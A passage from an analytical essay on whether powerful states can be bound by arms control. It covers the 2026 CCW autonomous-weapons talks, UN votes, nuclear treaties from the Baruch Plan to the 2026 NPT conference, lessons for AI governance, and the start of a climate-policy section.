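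India, which Reuters had named as an opponent in 2021, still wanted the group to "continue deliberations". Its ambassador said states face different security situations and warned against stigmatising new technologies. Singapore hoped for binding rules eventually, but its delegate said a treaty without the states that have significant capabilities would hardly be effective. The Philippines, however, had already said the subject should not be left mainly to the great military powers.

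### The Review Conference of November 2026

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) went to Geneva with a proposal to start negotiating binding rules and finish within a year. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition had asked for the same limit in a joint statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) published four days before the meeting opened.

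A dispute about who could speak took up much of the week. On the first day, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), an automatic transcript of the preparatory committee's opening session, Russia had already complained in September that observers made "accusatory, politicized statements" against states in 2022 and 2023, the first two years of its full-scale war in Ukraine. Russia let them speak at the preparatory meeting only on technical matters and insisted that this set no precedent.

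The review conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, according to Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, quoted in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Delegates met informally, mostly behind closed doors, and did not review the convention. States not party to the convention were excluded from the negotiations, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the president in protest. Rauf partly blamed the European Union, which he said many delegations increasingly saw as disruptive and hypocritical.

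Russia therefore had at least one motive for objecting that was unrelated to its weapons programmes. It was using the same tactic to resist both a treaty and criticism of the war, which complicates the view that capability explains the deadlock.

The talks ran past their Friday deadline, according to *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, an AFP report reposted by Head Topics. A draft that AFP saw would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol" that mainly wrote existing law on armed conflict into a new agreement. One diplomat said that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, but Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "Nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia.

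Early on Saturday morning, the parties agreed that the experts should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The agreed wording does not include "negotiate", and according to Rauf, the parties also dropped the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted. The experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, and any party can object then too.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. She stressed that such an agreement was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International told reporters that states were "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles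 Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Nakamitsu's optimism has a precedent. In 2002 the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, without saying whether it would be binding. A year later they adopted a binding protocol. This is an exception to the Guardian's statement, relayed by Antena 3, that the CCW has produced no new law in 30 years. However, the protocol mostly concerned clearing up after wars and did not ban any weapon.

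### The case against new law

Opponents of a separate treaty mainly argue that existing law is enough. Armies must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. An attack that breaks these rules is illegal whether a person or a machine selected the target, so they say a new treaty could add little except restrictions on lawful uses.

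Austria replied in September that without a common text, each country will interpret the old rules in its own way. A person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. Existing law requires a commander to weigh the likely harm to civilians, but it does not specify how much the commander must know about the weapon's behaviour before using it, so two armies could reach different answers.

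The history of the experts' text is also evidence against the claim that existing law is enough. Brazil complained that the final version does not even recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. If all states thought the law was clear, they would lose nothing by repeating it. Some states may read the law differently, or expect others to use the restated version against them. In either case, they disagree about what the law requires.

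The argument that definitions are unsettled was stronger before September 2026. The American delegate acknowledged that the group had long failed to agree on a description of these weapons, and praised the new one as clear and flexible. India still worries that a rule written now will not fit later technology. Italy agreed that the description was broad but saw this as a reason to refine it in negotiations.

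The argument from military need is harder to answer. When the enemy jams a drone's radio link, its pilot loses control, but a drone that can finish the attack on its own may still hit its target. РБК-Україна reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one by hand. American Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted by Deen, said drones caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine.

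Those casualties show the value of drones more than the value of letting drones choose their targets. Ukrainian manufacturers expect a human to keep making the decision to strike, and Ukraine was among the states the Guardian listed as open to a protocol, even though few countries need new weapons more urgently. Military need is also a weaker objection to the ICRC's proposal than to a general ban. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable systems, which are of little use to an army, as well as those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

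### Votes in the General Assembly

A resolution goes first to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where all 193 members can vote, and then to the full Assembly, usually in December. The table shows the votes for, votes against and abstentions on the four resolutions about autonomous weapons.

| Year | What the text asked for | First Committee | Full Assembly | United States | Russia | Israel |
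|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A UN report on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Yes | No | Abstained |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York open to all states | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Yes | No | Abstained |
| 2025 | Completion of the CCW text, with a view to negotiations | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | No | No | No |
| 2026 | Negotiations on rules | 163–5, with 25 abstaining or absent | – | No | No | No |

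The committee figures for the middle two years come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) is the official record of the 2025 plenary vote.

Small changes in these totals mean little. In 2023 the resolution had 12 fewer votes in favour in the Assembly than in the committee, mostly because ten fewer states voted. Comparing the 163 committee votes of 2026 with the 166 Assembly votes of 2024 is therefore misleading. In committee, the 2026 text did slightly better than the 2024 one, although it called for negotiations and the United States had changed sides. The sponsors seem to have lost very few votes by demanding more.

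Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted no in 2026, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea have not opposed any of the four resolutions, but reports describe them as reluctant to accept binding law. Their voting records therefore make them look more willing to sign a treaty than they are.

A no vote can be just as poor a guide to a state's position. In December 2025 the Assembly voted on a resolution demanding human control over the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The opponents included six of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Yet Britain,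 France and the United States had jointly pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they were evidently not voting against human control as such. They may have objected because the text presented it as a measure "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal they do not want the UN to press on them.

On the same day, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed a resolution on military AI in general, which 167 states supported. The resolution's main new element was three days of informal talks in Geneva, which could not have bound the United States to anything. A general dislike of UN rule-making may therefore explain the US vote better than fear of losing a capability does.

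### Summits on military AI

States have also tried non-binding agreements. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. A similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024.

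At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text. The supporters included Canada, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The text's 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, and testing and risk assessment. It asked states to share information about their national oversight only where their own security allowed.

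The legal force of a treaty does not seem to be the main obstacle, since by 2026 neither power would sign even non-binding texts, which both had signed in 2023. Several delegates at A Coruña said that strained relations between the United States and Europe had also made some governments hesitant to sign. A large power that stays out can evidently discourage other states from joining.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. The Netherlands endorsed the text anyway, and took little risk in doing so because the principles left its forces free to use AI weapons.

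### How far capability explains the refusals

The United States switched from yes to no in 2025, after a change of president but no change in capability large enough to explain it. Israel moved from abstaining to voting no the same year. India voted against the 2023 resolution but abstained in 2024 under the same prime minister. A state's vote therefore depends on its government, its allies and the wording of the text, as well as on its weapons.

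The United States opposed treaty talks under both Biden and Trump, though the two administrations differed in how politely they did so. This continuity fits the structural explanation better.

Capability only loosely predicts opposition. Belarus and Mali, both close to Russia, voted against the 2023 resolution although neither is a leading developer of autonomous weapons. Turkey, South Korea and Ukraine develop advanced drones but have not led the opposition. Capability has more bearing on how much a refusal matters, since a treaty could do without Mali far more easily than without the United States, Russia and Israel.

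Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate at the Geneva conference by objecting under the consensus rule, as Panama or any other party could have done. The conference therefore did not test the capability veto, and it leaves open how much a treaty without the military powers would achieve.

The September statements are stronger evidence of refusal than of a coordination failure. A government in an assurance game would be expected to say that it could accept limits if its rivals did, and to ask how it could check on them. Neither Russia nor the United States did so. The nearest thing was an American suggestion that states voluntarily share how they apply the law to these weapons, which the delegate called a confidence-building measure. Governments may say different things in private, and the American delegation told the November conference that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control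 over such weapons that week. But the talks have not got far enough for anyone to have to argue about inspections.

Inspections would be difficult even if Russia and the United States changed their minds. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can differ only in their software, which a state could change after the inspectors left. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, inspectors would need access to the code, which would reveal how to defeat the weapon.

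Both governments sent experts to the talks for years, and Russia's delegate spoke openly of the weapons' advantages, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their refusal. They may still be misjudging their own interests. Before the conference, the UN human rights office warned that unless states banned autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain them. A power that leads today could end up defending itself against cheap copies. Governments that came to believe this would have a selfish reason for restraint.

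The CCW has restrained a military power this way before. In 1995 its parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, under the same consensus rule. The United States had been developing laser weapons that could damage eyesight, but the Pentagon renounced blinding as a purpose a few weeks before the parties agreed. It could do so because the ban still let it use lasers to aim weapons and measure distance. Giving up autonomous weapons would be much harder, because they are spreading through the armies of the states that would have to give them up.

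The majority has still won concessions from the states that can refuse. The experts' task has moved from discussing the weapons to listing the elements of an instrument to elaborating the instrument itself. Russia resisted the last step for five days but then accepted it, though it could have ended the talks by objecting again. A diplomat quoted by The Jerusalem Post said a protocol was still possible, although the military powers had put many obstacles in its way. When the experts recommend a legal form in 2028, they will again need the consent of Russia and the Trump administration.

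## Nuclear weapons: when public alarm changed policy and when it did not

The talks on autonomous weapons are too recent to show whether decades of alarm can change what a military power wants, but nuclear weapons have an eighty-year record. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of the bomb in 1946, agreed to stop testing it in the atmosphere in 1963, and agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles in 1987. Each time, scientists, protesters or governments without the bomb had pressed for limits. Comparing these cases tests premise 5, that more concern elsewhere does not change the holders' interest.

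### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had dropped two on Japan five months earlier. A group of advisers led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, drafted a plan for the State Department. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they wanted a UN agency to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could serve a weapons programme. The plants would be spread across several countries, so that no state would gain much if the system broke down.

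President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. On 14 June Baruch told the commission it had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts for the Carnegie Endowment. Baruch's version was harder on the Soviet Union than Oppenheimer's. It removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up little until later.

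Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would destroy all their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the veto would stay. In December, 10 of the commission's 12 members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had several causes and removing any one would not have saved the plan.

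Both governments knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, but knowing that a weapon is terrible is different from fearing an arms race, so this case does not prove that awareness is useless. Stalin does not appear to have feared either the bomb's effects or a race to build more bombs. In Washington, General Leslie Groves, who had headed the bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four, but secrecy rules stifled that debate. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

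The United States therefore behaved like the leader in the earlier worked example that sees little reason to negotiate because it thinks its rival is too weak to follow. That belief was wrong, so the US refusal came partly from ignorance, contrary to premise 4. Even so, Zaidi and Dafoe do not think better information would have been enough. They list changes that might have led to agreement, including leaders who were "radically more concerned" about an arms race, but they regard that one as a very distant possibility.

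They also find that the trade-off between transparency and security, which Coe and Vaynman describe, was severe here. The United States wanted to know what the Soviet Union was building, and Stalin saw foreign inspectors as a danger to his programme and his regime. Baruch put much of his effort into abolishing the Security Council veto, which critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann thought pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could only threaten war, and they would not need a Council vote to do that, so abolishing the formal veto would have left the capability veto in place.

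Public alarm pushed American policy both toward and away from international control of atomic weapons. In October 1945, 67 per cent of Americans wanted countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, and domestic pressure led Truman to commit to the principle of international control. But a month earlier, about 70 per cent had opposed sharing the bomb's secret, and support for international control fell in February 1946 when newspapers reported that Soviet spies were after that secret. Some officials also calculated that negotiations would satisfy the public and that they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed.

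Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. The case is still good evidence that concern about a technology may not lead to restraint when people also fear a rival who might get it.

### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

The next wave of alarm was about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of them died that September, and more than 30 million Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Scientists later found that milk and children's teeth contained strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions that the body stores in bone. In 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In November 1961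 an estimated 50,000 American women joined a one-day protest called Women Strike for Peace.

The nuclear powers had stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb ever built. Talks on a complete ban stalled over inspections. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three.

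In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in less than two weeks on a partial ban on nuclear tests. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but left underground tests legal.

Historians disagree about how much of this was due to the protests. Jerome Wiesner, President John F. Kennedy's science adviser, gave Pauling and the campaign groups Women Strike for Peace and SANE most of the credit for moving Kennedy towards the treaty. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against the bomb, also thinks public pressure was essential.

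But both leaders had their own reasons to want a test ban. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he hoped a ban would hinder China's programme. Khrushchev had quarrelled with China and wanted better relations with the West. Both countries had also just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so they had less need for further testing. The protests had been strong for years before 1963, while the missile crisis and the Soviet break with China were recent, so those two events explain the timing better.

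The protests better explain which tests the treaty banned. The treaty ended the fallout that had frightened people but did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers tested more after signing it than before, nearly always underground. The movement against testing shrank once the fallout was gone.

Concern outside the United States also contributed to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Japanese fishermen and petitioners helped make fallout an international issue, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing a month after the Bikini explosion. But the strongest pressure on Kennedy came from American parents, who could vote. France and China refused to sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and the next year France announced that it would move its tests underground.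 Outside pressure had helped to change how France tested its weapons, though France could still keep developing them.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain between unequals

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire any and lets international inspectors check its civilian nuclear plants. In return, it gets access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, with no deadline, that the five will negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament.

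Many governments without nuclear weapons wanted a treaty to stop their spread. Ireland had campaigned for one since 1958, and the UN General Assembly unanimously backed the idea in 1961. But the talks made real progress only when the superpowers wanted the treaty too. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, even though they were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War. Other states, such as Mexico and Sweden, won stronger wording on disarmament and peaceful nuclear technology but could not change the division between states allowed to keep nuclear weapons and states that had to forgo them.

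Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this cooperation between enemies in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Early on, each superpower had seen how disruptive it was when an ally got the bomb, as China did in 1964. Stopping this everywhere required some coercion, which worked only if the superpowers acted together, like firms in a cartel. But they lacked the resources to coerce every state, so most had to comply voluntarily. The treaty's benefits gave those states a reason to comply, and the superpowers could then concentrate enforcement on the few that held out.

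This account fits a case from 1977, when Soviet satellites spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, and Western governments pressed South Africa to call off the test. The account fits less well with Israel, India and Pakistan, which stayed out of the treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway. Enforcement was evidently weaker when a superpower wanted the state's help with other matters.

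More than 30 states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons, and nine now have them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear powers. Some countries would have gone without the bomb anyway, because it is expensive and an ally already protected them. Coe and Vaynman nonetheless conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation.

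The treaty is the biggest success of nuclear diplomacy, but it is little evidence for or against premise 5. The worried majority and the most powerful nuclear states wanted the same thing, so the majority did not have to change anyone's interests. The superpowers were restricting other countries, and they have done least to carry out the one part meant to restrict them.

### The freeze movement and the 1987 missile treaty

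American protest against nuclear weapons peaked in the early 1980s. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This "freeze" was simple enough to put on a ballot paper. In polls, about seven in ten Americans usually supported it. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York. That autumn, ten states voted on a freeze, and nine approved it.

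The movement got much less from Congress. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but it was non-binding, and the Senate did not follow. Later the same month the House released money for the MX, a new long-range missile. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Support for the freeze was broad, but voters cared more about the economy. Support was also much weaker when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union might come out ahead or cheat.

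Western Europeans were protesting against particular missiles. After the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, which could reach any Western European capital, NATO decided in 1979 to station new American missiles in Europe from 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have such missiles. Well over a million Europeans marched in October 1983, but the American missiles began to arrive the following month and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

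Four years later, in December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of them.

Supporters of the antinuclear movement say it forced a hostile president to negotiate. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that protest helped push a reluctant Reagan administration into negotiations, and Wittner credits the movement with much of what followed. The zero option borrowed from the demands of European protesters, although some of Reagan's officials liked it mainly because they expected Moscow to refuse.

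Others point to Reagan himself, who had long disliked nuclear weapons and wanted to abolish them. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates his softer policy towards Moscow to January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. She attributes it largely to events of the previous autumn, including a NATO exercise that seemed to have alarmed Soviet leaders. That autumn Reagan also watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

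The timing gives more support to the case for crediting Gorbachev. The United States had proposed zero missiles on both sides in 1981, and the 1987 treaty roughly matched that offer, so the Soviet Union had changed its position more. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on arms, and in February 1987 he stopped insisting that a missile deal depend on limits to Reagan's missile defence programme. Defenders of NATO's policy add that he would have had no reason to trade away the SS-20s if the protesters had kept the American missiles out of Europe.

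Protest may still have influenced Gorbachev by another route. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista traced how Soviet scientists took up arguments for restraint from Western colleagues and brought them to their leaders. If he is right, concern abroad did change what a nuclear power wanted, through a few people its leader trusted. It also took a new leader willing to listen, since Gorbachev's predecessors had heard similar arguments and done much less with them.

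### Treaties that wait for the holders and treaties that do not

A treaty's drafters can decide whether nuclear-armed states must ratify it before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, will take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. All 44 had nuclear reactors at the time and had taken part in the negotiations. Russia, China and Britain insisted on this kind of condition so that India, Pakistan and Israel could not stay outside the treaty.

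In 1996, India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which worked by consensus. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. This avoided the consensus rule, but the treaty could not enter into force until 44 listed states had ratified it, so each of them gained a formal veto. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Nearly 180 states have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force because it lacks ratification by nine of the 44: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Egypt, Iran and North Korea.

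Even so, the ban has had some effect. From 1999 to mid-2026, North Korea was the only state known to have set off a nuclear explosion. This is partly because the older nuclear powers had enough data from some 2,000 earlier tests to maintain their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments, so they might have tested less even without the ban. But the treaty's worldwide network of sensors also makes a secret test of any size risky.

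The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, took the opposite approach by requiring only 50 ratifications, from any states, and it entered into force in January 2021. Members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let others station them on their territory, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty has not removed any warheads.

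Supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons hope to make the weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did with chemical weapons and landmines. This could work slowly, through banks that stop lending to weapons makers or voters in countries that host American bombs. It could also fail, and six years is too short to tell. The test-ban treaty has a more serious design problem, because it cannot take effect until every country on a set list ratifies it. The list was meant to keep nuclear-armed states from staying out, but it also lets any one of them stop the treaty from binding the rest.

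### The nuclear bargain in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had restricted each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in November, but at the end of that month the president of the UN General Assembly said the world had no binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

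The NPT's members meet about every five years to review it, and their conference of April and May 2026 failed, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. In the final dispute, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the text forward.

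The nuclear powers had weakened the text well before that. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear powers forced the removal of passages calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, along with milder requests for transparency. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail* notes that a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START also disappeared. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that a paragraph on nuclear weapons shared with allies had shrunk to a non-committal acknowledgement by the third revision and disappeared by the fourth. France had announced closer nuclear cooperation with eight European partners less than two months before the conference.

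The quarrel over Iran therefore explains little about what the conference could have achieved. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, doubts that even an agreed document would have dealt with the main problems. All the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals and some are enlarging them. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* describes a deeper danger, that states will treat the treaty's obligations as separate when each was a condition of the others. If the five recognised nuclear-weapon states no longer feel bound by their promise to disarm, other members may eventually question their own promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

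Rival powers can reach agreement despite geopolitical tension. In 1985, with nuclear arsenals near their Cold War height, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to get a consensus at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chatham House cites this to argue that the powers could cooperate again. But in 1985 both still wanted the treaty to work and saw the conference as a way to strengthen it.

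In late October 2026 a General Assembly committee passed a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions, the 33rd year in a row that such a resolution had passed. Jiji Press (2026) reported that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were among those against, while the United States and France abstained. Japan itself relies on American nuclear protection and has not joined the prohibition treaty. That treaty has only 75 parties, half the number that voted for the resolution, so as with autonomous weapons, far more governments will vote for a goal than will accept an obligation.

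The world's arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to some 12,000, but these yearly votes contributed little to the decline. Much of it came before the first vote, in 1994, and most of it followed deals between Washington and Moscow or decisions each made alone as the Cold War ended.

The prohibition treaty held its first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The parties adopted a declaration that called for an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons and for human control over them. They also set up a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

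Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons argued that the meeting had still influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its test veterans the week before, and France had widened its compensation law that week. The timing is suggestive, but veterans and test victims had campaigned in both countries for decades. Compensating people for past tests is also a much smaller concession for a nuclear power than giving up its weapons.

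### What carries over to AI

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, by Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The main nuclear agreements mostly support this finding.

| Agreement | What it restricted | What the nuclear powers could still do |
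|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Test underground |
| NPT, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | Keep and improve their own |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Put similar missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed strategic warheads | Keep thousands more in storage |

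A possible exception is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nearly all defences against each other's missiles. But those defences worked badly, and each side could rely on the threat of retaliation instead.

A similarly limited AI agreement might stop the training of systems above a certain size but leave existing ones in use. Governments would accept it more readily if they thought the next generation would add little. Nuclear powers could accept cuts because a state that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such obvious plateau in the strategic value of AI, so stopping at any given level would seem a greater sacrifice.

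Verification also worked because the restricted objects were large and countable. Inspectors can count missiles, and aircraft can sample the air for fallout without entering the other country. An AI model, by contrast, is a set of files that someone can copy in minutes and hide on ordinary hardware. Warheads are no less dangerous once counted, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once others know about it. As Emery-Xu and colleagues write, "an enumerated digital arsenal is a compromised arsenal." Chips and data centres are AI's closest equivalents to uranium and missile silos, but counting them does not show what they are computing.

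Another difference is that governments built and owned the bombs, so Kennedy could stop an American test with an order. A president would usually need a law to bind the private firms that build frontier AI. AI is also worth far more to the civilian economy than nuclear energy was in 1946, which gives more people a reason to oppose limits. But unlike the builders of the first bombs, AI firms have customers, investors and staff who can put pressure on them.

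The NPT is the precedent that carries over to AI most easily, because it requires the least of states that already have the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation, combined with norms on use, the only multilateral approach to powerful military technology with a strong historical record. The United States and China might jointly keep the most dangerous systems from spreading and offer other countries civilian AI in return. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, they would need to make that offer because they would lack the resources to coerce everyone. But other governments have watched the nuclear powers delete their own disarmament promises from a draft, and would be rash to accept a vague promise of future restraint.

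The history of fallout may be the closest guide to what public alarm about AI can achieve. Radioactive milk gave ordinary voters a personal reason to care about weapons policy, but Kennedy and Khrushchev could remove that reason without slowing the arms race. Americans' anger about data centres is similar, because Congress could meet most of their complaints while AI companies kept building more powerful systems.

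## Climate: wide support, consensus rules and conflict over costs

Public alarm about nuclear weapons rose and fell with events, but support for action on climate change has been broad for years. Researchers have measured that support unusually well, and governments have held climate negotiations nearly every year since 1995. Climate policy is therefore a good test of whether wide support is enough to bind powerful states.

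*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Eighty-nine per cent wanted more political action, 86 per cent thought people should try to fight global warming, and 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight it. The countries produce 96 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the University of Bonn's *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024). Interviewers reached random samples of people by phone in rich countries and in person in poor ones, which is more reliable than using online panels, as many polls on AI do.

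This support extends to the largest emitters. In China, 97 per cent wanted their government to do more, and about four in five said they would give the 1 per cent. Americans were among the least willing to give it, but almost half said they would, and about three-quarters wanted their government to do more.

People can say yes to an interviewer without giving up any money, so Andre and colleagues checked the income question on some 2,000 Americans who could divide real money between themselves and a climate charity. Those who had said yes gave more. Voters have been less willing to pay when a measure is on the ballot. Washington, a state that leans Democratic, rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018.

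People also underestimate their compatriots' willingness to contribute. The survey asked what share of them would give 1 per cent of their income, and the average guess was 43 per cent, according to the research site Our World in Data. The guesses were too low in every country. This could matter because some people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to. Carattini et al. (2017) reviewed the evidence and concluded that some people may behave this way even on global problems.

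Correcting people's underestimates of public support for climate action can raise support for climate policies, though the gains are probably small in practice. In an experiment, Andre and colleagues told some American adults how many of their compatriots try to fight global warming, or think that people should. This increased donations and support for climate policies, most of all among people sceptical about climate change. Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley (2019) also found that correct information raised support for climate policy, and that political elites underestimate support too. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages, including one that corrected this kind of misperception, on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. The best message raised support for climate policies by less than 3 percentage points, and none made people work harder at a dull task that paid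 for planting trees.

### Free-riding or a domestic fight

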